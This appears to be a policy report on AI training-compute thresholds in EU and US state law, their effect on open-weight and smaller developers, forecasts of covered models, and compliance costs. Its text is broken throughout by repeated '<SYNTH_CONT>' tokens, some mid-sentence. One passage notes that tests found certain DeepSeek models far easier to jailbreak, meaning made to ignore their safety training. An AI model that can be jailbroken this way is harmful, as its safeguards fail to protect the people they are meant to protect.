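Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this and still defend equal or stricter treatment of open weights. A developer that can't fix its model after release has more reason to test it properly beforehand. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act makes this argument about notification, calling early notice "especially important" for models that the developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release.

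Testing can be worth more for an open model because its flaws can stay in use longer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that causes $1 million of harm a week, and that testing would find it. A closed developer that patches the flaw after three weeks limits the harm to $3 million, so the test is worth about $150,000. If copies of an open model stay in use for two years, the harm reaches $104 million and the test is worth about $5.2 million. The numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two test values depends only on how long the flaw lasts. On this view, the extra cost to open-weight developers is fair because it reflects harm they would otherwise leave to other people.

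The strongest reply is that the calculation should count only the harm that this release adds. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a criminal gains little from another one. The code of practice applies this reasoning to security, where a provider need not protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already public. The code also lets providers test a model less if it is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

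The joint letter adds that outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Outside scrutiny is useful, particularly for finding flaws that a developer's own staff would miss. But outsiders who find a flaw can't repair the copies that other people are running, so their work adds to testing before release but doesn't replace it.

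European practice has already moved towards this compromise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the code stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users because open-weight models are hard to monitor. The code also suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it to vetted users through the developer's own servers before publishing the weights. This gives the developer some revenue and time to find problems before the weights are published, but it also gives rivals time to catch up.

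Some researchers think the rules for open release are too weak. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a biology model that could lower the barriers to making bioweapons. The usual remedy would be to restrict access to the model, but the paper concludes that the EU AI Act doesn't seem to allow the classification that would require this.

### Open-weight models above the thresholds

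How much this matters depends on how many open-weight models cross a threshold. The table uses the developer's own compute figure where available. For two models, it uses the formula from the start of this report, which omits training after the main run.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Basis | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's own figure | Above | Below |
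| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, 2024) | Over 10^25 | Hugging Face's guide to the Act | Above | Probably below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula, with published size and data | Below | Below |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | About 1.9 × 10^25 | Formula, with assumed inputs | Probably above | Probably below |

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* covers the Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but falls below this threshold because it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and at 6 operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

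The estimate for Kimi K3 is much less certain. The Next Web reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.9 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 with that much data, it would have to use about 830 billion parameters per token, or 30% of the total. Heavy reinforcement learning after the main run could also raise the figure a lot.

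The heavier burden is mainly a European problem for now, since none of these four models seems to reach the US states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This supports the view that complaints about American thresholds are premature. It is less reassuring about safety. The Next Web also reports that K3 ranked above two leading closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on a blind coding leaderboard, so an open model can apparently compete with the best closed ones at some tasks while staying below the American threshold.

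In Europe, an open-weight developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission doesn't tie that phrase to a fixed level of capability, so the argument gets easier as the leading models improve. Meta would have a good case for Llama 3.1 in late 2026, when the leading models used about 25 times as much compute. The case for K3 would be harder because of its ranking. The Commission won't accept existing safeguards as a reason to drop the classification, but this matters less to open-weight developers than to closed ones, since others could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

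### Large companies that publish weights

Meta, Mistral and Nvidia signed the joint letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter doesn't mention compute thresholds. It is against bans on open weights and broad limits on distillation, so signing it isn't evidence that a company opposes transparency reports or testing.

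The three companies have different things to lose. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI models, and Shepard (2026) writes in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could raise those sales. Nvidia could therefore benefit from other companies' open models as well as its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

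Meta can easily afford a compliance team, so a company like it would worry instead about duties that money can't meet, such as recalling a model or guaranteeing that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, as PPC Land reported, while *Beyond the Binary* describes Mistral as committed to it. Mistral is based in France and can't leave the European market, so it has more reason to settle on a predictable way to comply. It is also the only one of the three developers for which fixed costs are likely to matter.

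The division between open and closed companies isn't clear-cut. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter when it appeared. A day later, Xinhua (2026), in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI.

### Small laboratories, nonprofits and Hugging Face

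Small open-weight developers are mostly below every threshold discussed here except 10^23. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, wrote in November 2025 that many American laboratories were releasing smaller models with more restrictive licences than their Chinese counterparts. Its examples include the nonprofit Ai2, whose Olmo models are fully open but mostly small. A developer like Ai2 fits the European exemption best because it doesn't try to charge for its models.

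For these laboratories, and for start-ups that build on open models, the greater danger is probably indirect. If a threshold leads a large developer to keep its weights private, the laboratories and start-ups lose a base model they couldn't afford to train. In July 2026 more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the Trump administration against a possible ban. According to The Indian Express, they argued that restricting access to foreign models could weaken American start-ups and create a monopoly among AI giants. Compute thresholds don't ban anything, but they would affect start-ups similarly if they reduced the supply of open models.

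Hugging Face has made a broader argument about competition, telling the White House science office in 2025 that "thoughtful policy can support innovation while ensuring that AI development remains competitive" (quoted in The Digital Insider's *Hugging Face calls for open-source focus in the AI Action Plan*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, sees competition rather than consolidation as essential to the industry's future, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

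Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this, because it hosts open-weight models and would have less to host if developers stopped publishing them. The European duties have little direct effect on it, because the Commission treats whoever uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it.

### Chinese developers

A Chinese developer comes under American or European law only through the market it serves. Uploading weights to a public site that Europeans can use counts as placing the model on the EU market, so the AI Act would apply to Moonshot as it does to Mistral. If Moonshot trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, it would also need a representative in the EU. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, but the Commission would find it hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

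Any developer based outside the EU can also explicitly exclude the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that then builds the model into a product becomes the model's provider. A small software firm could therefore acquire systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train, and might lack the training information it needs to fulfil them. The rule closes a loophole for foreign developers by moving the duties to their European customers, who can avoid them by choosing another model.

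Unequal enforcement could put American and European open-weight developers at a disadvantage. This is part of the joint letter's warning about driving innovation overseas. Hugging Face (2026) shows the number of models from popular Chinese organisations rising steeply compared with the American total. Thresholds probably didn't cause much of that rise, because the state laws don't apply below 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the smaller models and stricter licences that the ATOM Project describes look like commercial choices.

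China's government also publicly supports openness. Fortune (2026) describes President Xi Jinping's position as "pro-openness, anti-restriction" and close to Huang's. This helps Chinese laboratories abroad, but we can't infer from it whether a company like Moonshot would rather comply with the European rules, contest them or leave.

Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories, is more concerned about distillation than about open release. In its position on open-weight models, it calls the open weights "far less relevant" than the fact that an authoritarian state backs the companies doing the distilling. It wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, which it thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A compute threshold would do little to deter distillation, because distilling takes relatively little compute and the European count leaves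 out the compute used to train the original model.

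## How many developers a fixed threshold covers over time

A fixed compute threshold stops exempting small developers once their training runs grow past it. Supporters expect a high threshold to keep covering only a handful of rich companies, while Sacks predicted that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which ones have crossed a threshold.

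### Estimating compute from the outside

If a language model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) are public, outsiders can estimate its training compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs on each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four.

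Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. The inputs are close to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI lists at 3.8 × 10^25 operations in its database of AI models.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token. With 49 billion active and an assumed 30 trillion tokens:

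6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below both thresholds, however many parameters the model has in total. The result is safe for California, since the developer would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. It is much less certain for the EU, because the model would cross 10^25 with 34 trillion tokens, or if reinforcement learning added about 13% to the compute of the main run.

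Many developers publish neither a model's size nor the amount of data used to train it. Epoch AI then estimates the compute from the chips and training time, statements about cost, or benchmark scores. It tested the benchmark method by withholding the known compute of some models and predicting it from their scores. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is based on its scores, could therefore have used 7 × 10^24 and been below the European threshold.

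### Developers above each line

Epoch AI counts 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The count covers releases up to about mid-2025 and was still 33 in late November 2026.

Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure. Epoch's researchers included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. The table sorts the other 25 to show which developers a higher threshold would have excluded.

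| Threshold | Models at or above it | Developers | Developers dropped since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection AI, Nvidia |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 6 | ByteDance, Mistral |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 | Z.ai |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

The European threshold has covered the start-ups Inflection AI, Mistral and Z.ai as well as richer developers. Doubling it would drop Aramco, Huawei and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world, but keep Mistral and Z.ai. A company's spending on its largest training run depends on how much it wants a leading model as well as how much money it has. The list shrinks to five very well-funded developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) only at a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Meta is there only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch made the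 estimate.

The numbers near 10^25 are soft. There are another 22 models that the researchers believe are below the line but can't confidently rule out.

The firmest estimate above 10^26 is 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok-3. Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch's researchers label that figure speculative because they consider anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. A separate Epoch AI summary adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. Public estimates therefore put three models from two developers above the American threshold.

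The count of 33 is almost certainly too low because it omits the leading models of 2026. Four of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each set a new high on Epoch AI's capability index between February and June. Two more, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, were the top two by November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's model table also has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If EconoTimes is roughly right that leading models now use 10^27 FLOP, most of the newest ones are well above the American threshold, but nobody outside the companies can show this for each model.

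The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers far more models. At least 324 had probably exceeded it by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Official European figures may eventually show how many developers are above the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission is also reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October. That is more than double Epoch's 12 developers, but it isn't a count of companies above the threshold. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and it may have written to some to find out whether they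 have a systemic-risk model.

### Whether any model met California's threshold in 2025

Analysts disagreed about whether SB 53 covered any developer when Newsom signed it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concluded that no model met it. The Carnegie Endowment commentary *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) said that a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon.

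Singer and Phillips-Robins were right. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before the signing, and the model's estimated training compute is more than four times the threshold. "Several orders of magnitude" is also wrong, since even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was within a factor of five of the threshold by Epoch's figures.

Brookings also estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The two claims can't both be true, because a company's revenue matters under SB 53 only once it has a model above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate probably counts companies that pass the revenue test, whether or not they had trained a model that large.

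OpenAI's position in 2025 is less certain. The highest figure for an OpenAI model in Epoch's count is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. If that figure is 2.2 times too low, the true one is 1.4 × 10^26, so Singer and Phillips-Robins may well be right about OpenAI too.

Counting released models can also miss developers that the law already covers. SB 53 applies to a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*. A company could be covered months before the public knows about the model. Few companies had disclosed crossing the threshold when the law passed.

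### The forecast for 2027 and 2030

The projection that Epoch AI published in May 2025 is the source of a figure that lawyers and campaigners often repeat: about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its researchers produced it in four steps:

1. They projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, the performance that a dollar buys and the length of the run.
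2. They projected how many notable models developers would publish each year. A model is notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or the best at something.
3. They spread compute across those models in the pattern seen since 2010, when a few models each year came close to the largest run and most used far less.
4. They drew models at random from that distribution and counted those above each threshold.

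They then varied three inputs to get a range. The middle case extends past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. The conservative case assumes investment levels off once companies finish the data centres they are already building. The aggressive case assumes investors come to expect trillions of dollars from automation.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
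| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

At the start of December 2026, public estimates put three models above the threshold, compared with a forecast of 30, or 10 in the conservative case. Most of the gap could come from missing estimates, since the forecast includes only models whose compute someone can estimate and companies have become more secretive. The forecast also counts new training runs rather than releases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. Several of OpenAI's 2026 releases could also share a base model.

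The largest runs also seem to have grown more slowly than the median case assumed. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached between 6 and 7 × 10^27 FLOP by late November 2026, but EconoTimes reports about 10^27 for leading models. The comparison is rough because EconoTimes gave only an order of magnitude and Grok-3 may have been unusually large for its time.

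Chip supply also points to slower growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training run can grow faster than that only for a while, if its developer takes a bigger share of the world's chips or trains for longer. Spending by top developers shows less of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, in line with the median case, although those totals include the cost of serving customers.

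The forecast is also about models, but the burden of a law falls on developers. If five developers each train three new large models a year from 2027 to 2029, they add 45 models, and the law still covers only five developers. Under the state laws, each would write one safety framework and, over the three years, nine transparency reports. The number of models could therefore rise from 30 to more than 200 without any small developer crossing the threshold, so the forecast alone does not show that thresholds will soon reach start-ups.

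### When followers cross

A better way to see when smaller developers cross is to follow one of them. If its largest run takes C₀ FLOP today and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after:

t = ln(T ÷ C₀) ÷ ln(g) years

Suppose a developer's largest training run in mid-2025 used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 1% of Grok 4's compute, and that its compute grows as fast as the leaders'. If that growth is 4.6-fold a year, the developer crosses 10^25 FLOP in less than six months and 10^26 in about mid-2027. If it is 2.5-fold a year, the developer crosses 10^26 in autumn 2028.

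A fixed threshold of 10^26 will therefore fairly soon cover developers using a hundredth of the leaders' compute, if their compute grows as fast as the leaders'. But a training run at the American threshold costs about $190 million in chip time at October 2026 prices. A developer that can pay that has raised a lot of money, even if it has few sales.

Poor developers can cross the threshold only if the price of compute falls. H100 rental prices rose during 2026, so this may take longer than critics of fixed thresholds usually assume. Poor developers are much closer to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and some developers of modest size, such as the start-ups in Epoch's count, have already crossed it.

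### Why size has become a worse guide to capability

The number of developers above a threshold matters less if developers below it can build models that are just as capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw a weakening link between pretraining (the main training run) and capability in OpenAI's o1, and the same pattern appears in other models.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. Companies find such improvements by spending heavily on experiments before they commit to a long training run. The state laws' definition of training compute doesn't mention these experiments.

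Reinforcement learning adds capability after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a grader or another program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. European and state law both count this compute toward their thresholds, but it makes the total harder to check. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 70% of that amount for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, just over the American threshold, but an estimate based on the size of the model and its data would be far below it. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between scores and training compute may not hold for them.

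Compute used to run a model after its release doesn't count towards any of the thresholds. A model can work through a problem at length, as o1 does, or try it 100 times and keep the best answer. Both methods make each answer more expensive but leave training compute unchanged. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity, not actual use, but they suggest that the compute used to run models is becoming a larger part of what makes AI systems capable.

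A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger model. By the formula, this training takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than one two-hundredth of the American threshold. Generating the text takes more compute than that. It requires only the forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter for each token, so a larger model with one trillion active parameters would need 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer that wrote the text with its own large model would have a total of about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 12 times the compute of the training run alone but still below 10^25.

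A model's size also says little about how well its developer has protected it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 were below California's threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to ignore its safety training.)

Training compute is still related to capability to some extent, since benchmark scores predict it to within about a factor of two on average. A threshold can therefore still separate the largest general-purpose models from small ones. It is much worse at ranking models whose training compute differs by only a few times, as will be the case for companies just above and just below the threshold.

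### Ways of moving the line

Lawmakers can respond to growth in training runs by reviewing the threshold periodically, letting an agency change it, or tying it to the largest models.

California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but they will take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer directly, though not to include less well-resourced developers or those significantly behind the frontier. The enacted version protects developers from an agency extending the law on its own, but a small developer caught by an outdated threshold has to wait for the legislature to change it.

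The time between threshold reviews matters because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would equal a fiftieth of the largest run after one year and 1/250 after two. The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act every two years. If growth has slowed, the thresholds would go out of date more slowly.

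The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, and the Commission has said that it could adjust the value or add further thresholds. It could, for example, keep lighter duties at 10^25 and apply the heavier ones only above a higher threshold, which would help developers like Mistral while keeping them under some oversight. On Epoch's figures, raising the single threshold to 5 × 10^25 would leave seven of the 12 developers below it.

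Delegation should be faster than legislation, but so far it hasn't been used to move the threshold. From September 2024 to June 2025, a pool of outside experts run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) helped the Commission by producing six reports, one of them on training compute thresholds. An agency that raises a threshold may be blamed if a newly exempt model causes harm, while leaving the threshold alone burdens companies that few voters have heard of.

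Heim and Koessler describe a relative threshold that would move with the largest model, staying a factor of ten below it. In the median case of the forecast above, 11 notable models published in 2030 have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, whereas 235 models have by then passed the fixed threshold of 10^26. The range for the relative threshold is 3 to 56 models, and even 56 would be manageable for a regulator.

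A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run requires someone to know how large that run was. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 operations, while a tenth of EconoTimes' figure of 10^27 is 10^26, the same as the current American threshold. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 would be covered under the lower threshold and exempt under the higher one, and it couldn't find out which was right. A regulator could solve this by collecting compute figures confidentially and publishing each year's threshold in advance.

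A single company can also move a relative threshold. If xAI trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and exempt Claude Opus 4, which used an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, even if xAI's new model was no better than Opus 4.

A threshold that rises with the largest model would weaken safety more than a fixed one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If Grok 4 is the starting point, that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, and a model trained with 4 × 10^28 FLOP, 80 times as much as Grok 4, would be exempt. If a model of that size could help someone build a weapon, it could still do so after another developer had trained a larger one.

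Followers could become exempt sooner than that. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run grows about 2.6-fold in seven months, so a threshold kept at a tenth of the largest run would by then be about a quarter of the older leading model's compute. A developer that matched that model with less than a quarter of its compute would be exempt. This would help a small developer that has found a more efficient method, but the rule would miss a model as capable as one the regulator was worried about.

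## What compliance costs, and whether such costs deter entry

A threshold law affects competition only to the extent that its duties are costly, and nobody seems to have published what a covered developer pays to comply. Legislatures have estimated their own spending, researchers have estimated the cost of other parts of the EU's AI Act, and a trade group's $600 billion figure measures something else. Any estimate of a developer's yearly compliance cost is therefore an assumption for now.

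### What officials have estimated

In August 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on outside consultants and eight staff to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated to developers' duties, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee didn't estimate developers' costs, including the cost of the independent audits that the bill then required of large developers every year from 2030.

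The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the same state figures in September. These analyses are meant to tell legislators what a bill will cost the state, so the gap is normal. But it means California chose its cutoffs without an official estimate of how much they would save anyone.

Legislators responded to concerns about cost anyway. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and put the audits off until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill's authors had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee (2025).

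Supporters of SB 53 expected compliance costs to be small. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that it would put no burden on smaller companies and that its demands on large ones were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The claim about large companies is plausible for laboratories that already published safety frameworks. The claim about smaller companies isn't quite right, because a low-revenue developer above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a short transparency report. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* criticizes opponents of state AI laws for not estimating the "relatively modest" costs. That criticism is fair, but the claim that the costs are modest also needs an estimate to support it.

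There also seems to be no official estimate of what New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. Part of that cost will become known, because large developers have to fund the new office that regulates them. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to pay all of the office's direct and indirect costs, with no cap, and a large developer that hasn't paid its share may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 and expected more staff within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

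The same department already bills cryptocurrency firms, and its formula for them suggests how it might divide the AI office's costs among developers. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains that each firm pays a supervision charge that rises with its size, and the firms split the remaining costs equally. If the AI office cost $6 million a year and five developers split $4 million of that equally, each would pay at least $800,000. That is 0.13% of revenue for a developer with $600 million and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The department hasn't said it will use this formula for AI.

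Illinois's annual audit seems to have no official price either.

### What the European figures measure

The European Commission's impact assessment estimated that compliance, including verification, would add costs equal to 6–10% of the investment in a high-risk system, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The estimate doesn't cover the duties that now begin at 10^25 FLOP, because the assessment accompanied the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no duties for general-purpose models.

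Applying the percentage to large training runs would also be a mistake, because a company's documentation doesn't grow in proportion to the compute it uses. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system cost about €170,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Taking 6–10% of the cost of that run would put compliance at $11 million to $19 million.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites higher compliance costs of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and as much as €400,000 for some types. The 17% comes from a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues, who had worked on the Commission-funded cost study. Both figures are upper limits, and neither includes the cost of the systemic-risk duties.

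Companies' own accounts may not show what compliance costs. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) points out that the time engineers spend answering regulators' questions is recorded as research spending, not compliance. Large laboratories' compliance costs can also be overstated, because they would run many of their safety tests without a law. Two honest accountants could put the same company's compliance cost at $500,000 or $50 million, depending on whether they counted its safety team.

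### Three developers and two bills

Suppose three developers, with annual revenues of $20 million, $600 million and $50 billion, have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Complying with a law like SB 53 takes six people at $500,000 each in salary and overheads, or $3 million a year.

A continuing independent audit would cost more. If sixteen outside evaluators work on it all year and the developer needs eight more staff to respond to them, the audit adds $12 million at the same $500,000 per person, bringing the total to $15 million.

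| Compared with | $3 million a year | $15 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $20 million | 15% | 75% |
| Revenue of $600 million | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Revenue of $50 billion | 0.006% | 0.03% |
| Chip time for one 10^26 run ($190 million) | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| Chip time for one 10^25 run ($19 million) | 16% | 79% |

None of the three state laws would impose the heavy costs in the first row, because that developer's revenue is below their $500 million threshold. The developer would have to pay those costs if it sold in Europe, where there is no revenue test.

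The same bill looks much smaller next to the cost of the training run, even for the start-up. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69.4 million chip-hours, so $3 million is equivalent to a rise of about four cents in the hourly rent of a chip, and $15 million to about 22 cents. The rise in H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis recorded between October 2025 and March 2026 added about $45 million to the cost of such a run, which mattered more to a new developer than either bill would.

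The comparison is much less reassuring at 10^25 FLOP, where the lower compliance cost adds 16% to the cost of chip time and the higher one nearly doubles it.

The costlier duty is a heavier burden on the middle developer when measured against profit instead of revenue. If that developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it earns $120 million a year, and a $15 million bill takes an eighth of that. At the same margin, the bill takes 0.15% of the largest developer's profit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defends an expensive duty of this kind, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe, because covered developers are few and have the resources to bear it. That reasoning holds for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but for one that has just crossed $500 million, it depends on the cost of a safety case, which nobody has estimated.

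The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment only of developers in its top tier, so the middle developer would be exempt. It could still need the annual audit.

### A newcomer's sums

A fixed cost keeps a company out of a market only if it exceeds the profit the company would otherwise expect to make. For a start-up, the relevant cost is what its investors expect the law to cost over the company's life.

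Suppose a founder wants to raise $1 billion for a company that has a 20% chance of passing $500 million in annual revenue within four years, and fails otherwise. If it succeeds, it pays the higher compliance cost of $15 million a year from the fifth year on. Investors who discount future money at 20% a year would put the expected cost at about $7 million today, or 0.7% of the raise.

Without a size test, the company would also pay $15 million in each of its first four years, and the total would be about $46 million, or 4.6% of the raise. With the cheaper bill, the totals would be $1.4 million and $9 million.

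A compliance cost of 0.7% would deter only ventures that were barely worth funding, while 4.6% might deter a few more. The example leaves out release delays, but for paperwork and audits alone, a size test seems to remove most of the deterrent at 10^26 FLOP, and the remaining cost is small compared with the price of chips.

### Evidence from European privacy law

The closest thing to evidence on deterrence comes from other fields. Opponents of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators began enforcing on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data.

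In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. These vendors supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

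Economists usually measure market concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. If four vendors have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 3,000. If websites drop the smallest vendor and the others keep their relative sizes, the index rises 19%, to about 3,580. So the rise that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found was substantial, and much of it came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook. But the drop in vendors and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018, except among the advertising vendors that regulators watched most closely.

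The study is a comparison over time, so other events that week could have contributed, though the timing makes the GDPR the obvious cause. It is weaker evidence about compute thresholds. The GDPR applied to the small vendors themselves, and it made websites answerable for how their vendors handled data, which gave websites a reason to prefer well-known vendors. Under the state laws, a small laboratory is likely to be exempt, and a company takes on no duty by building on its model.

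The parallel holds in one respect. A cautious bank might prefer a model whose developer publishes an audited safety framework, so a small laboratory could lose the sale even though the law imposes no requirements on it.

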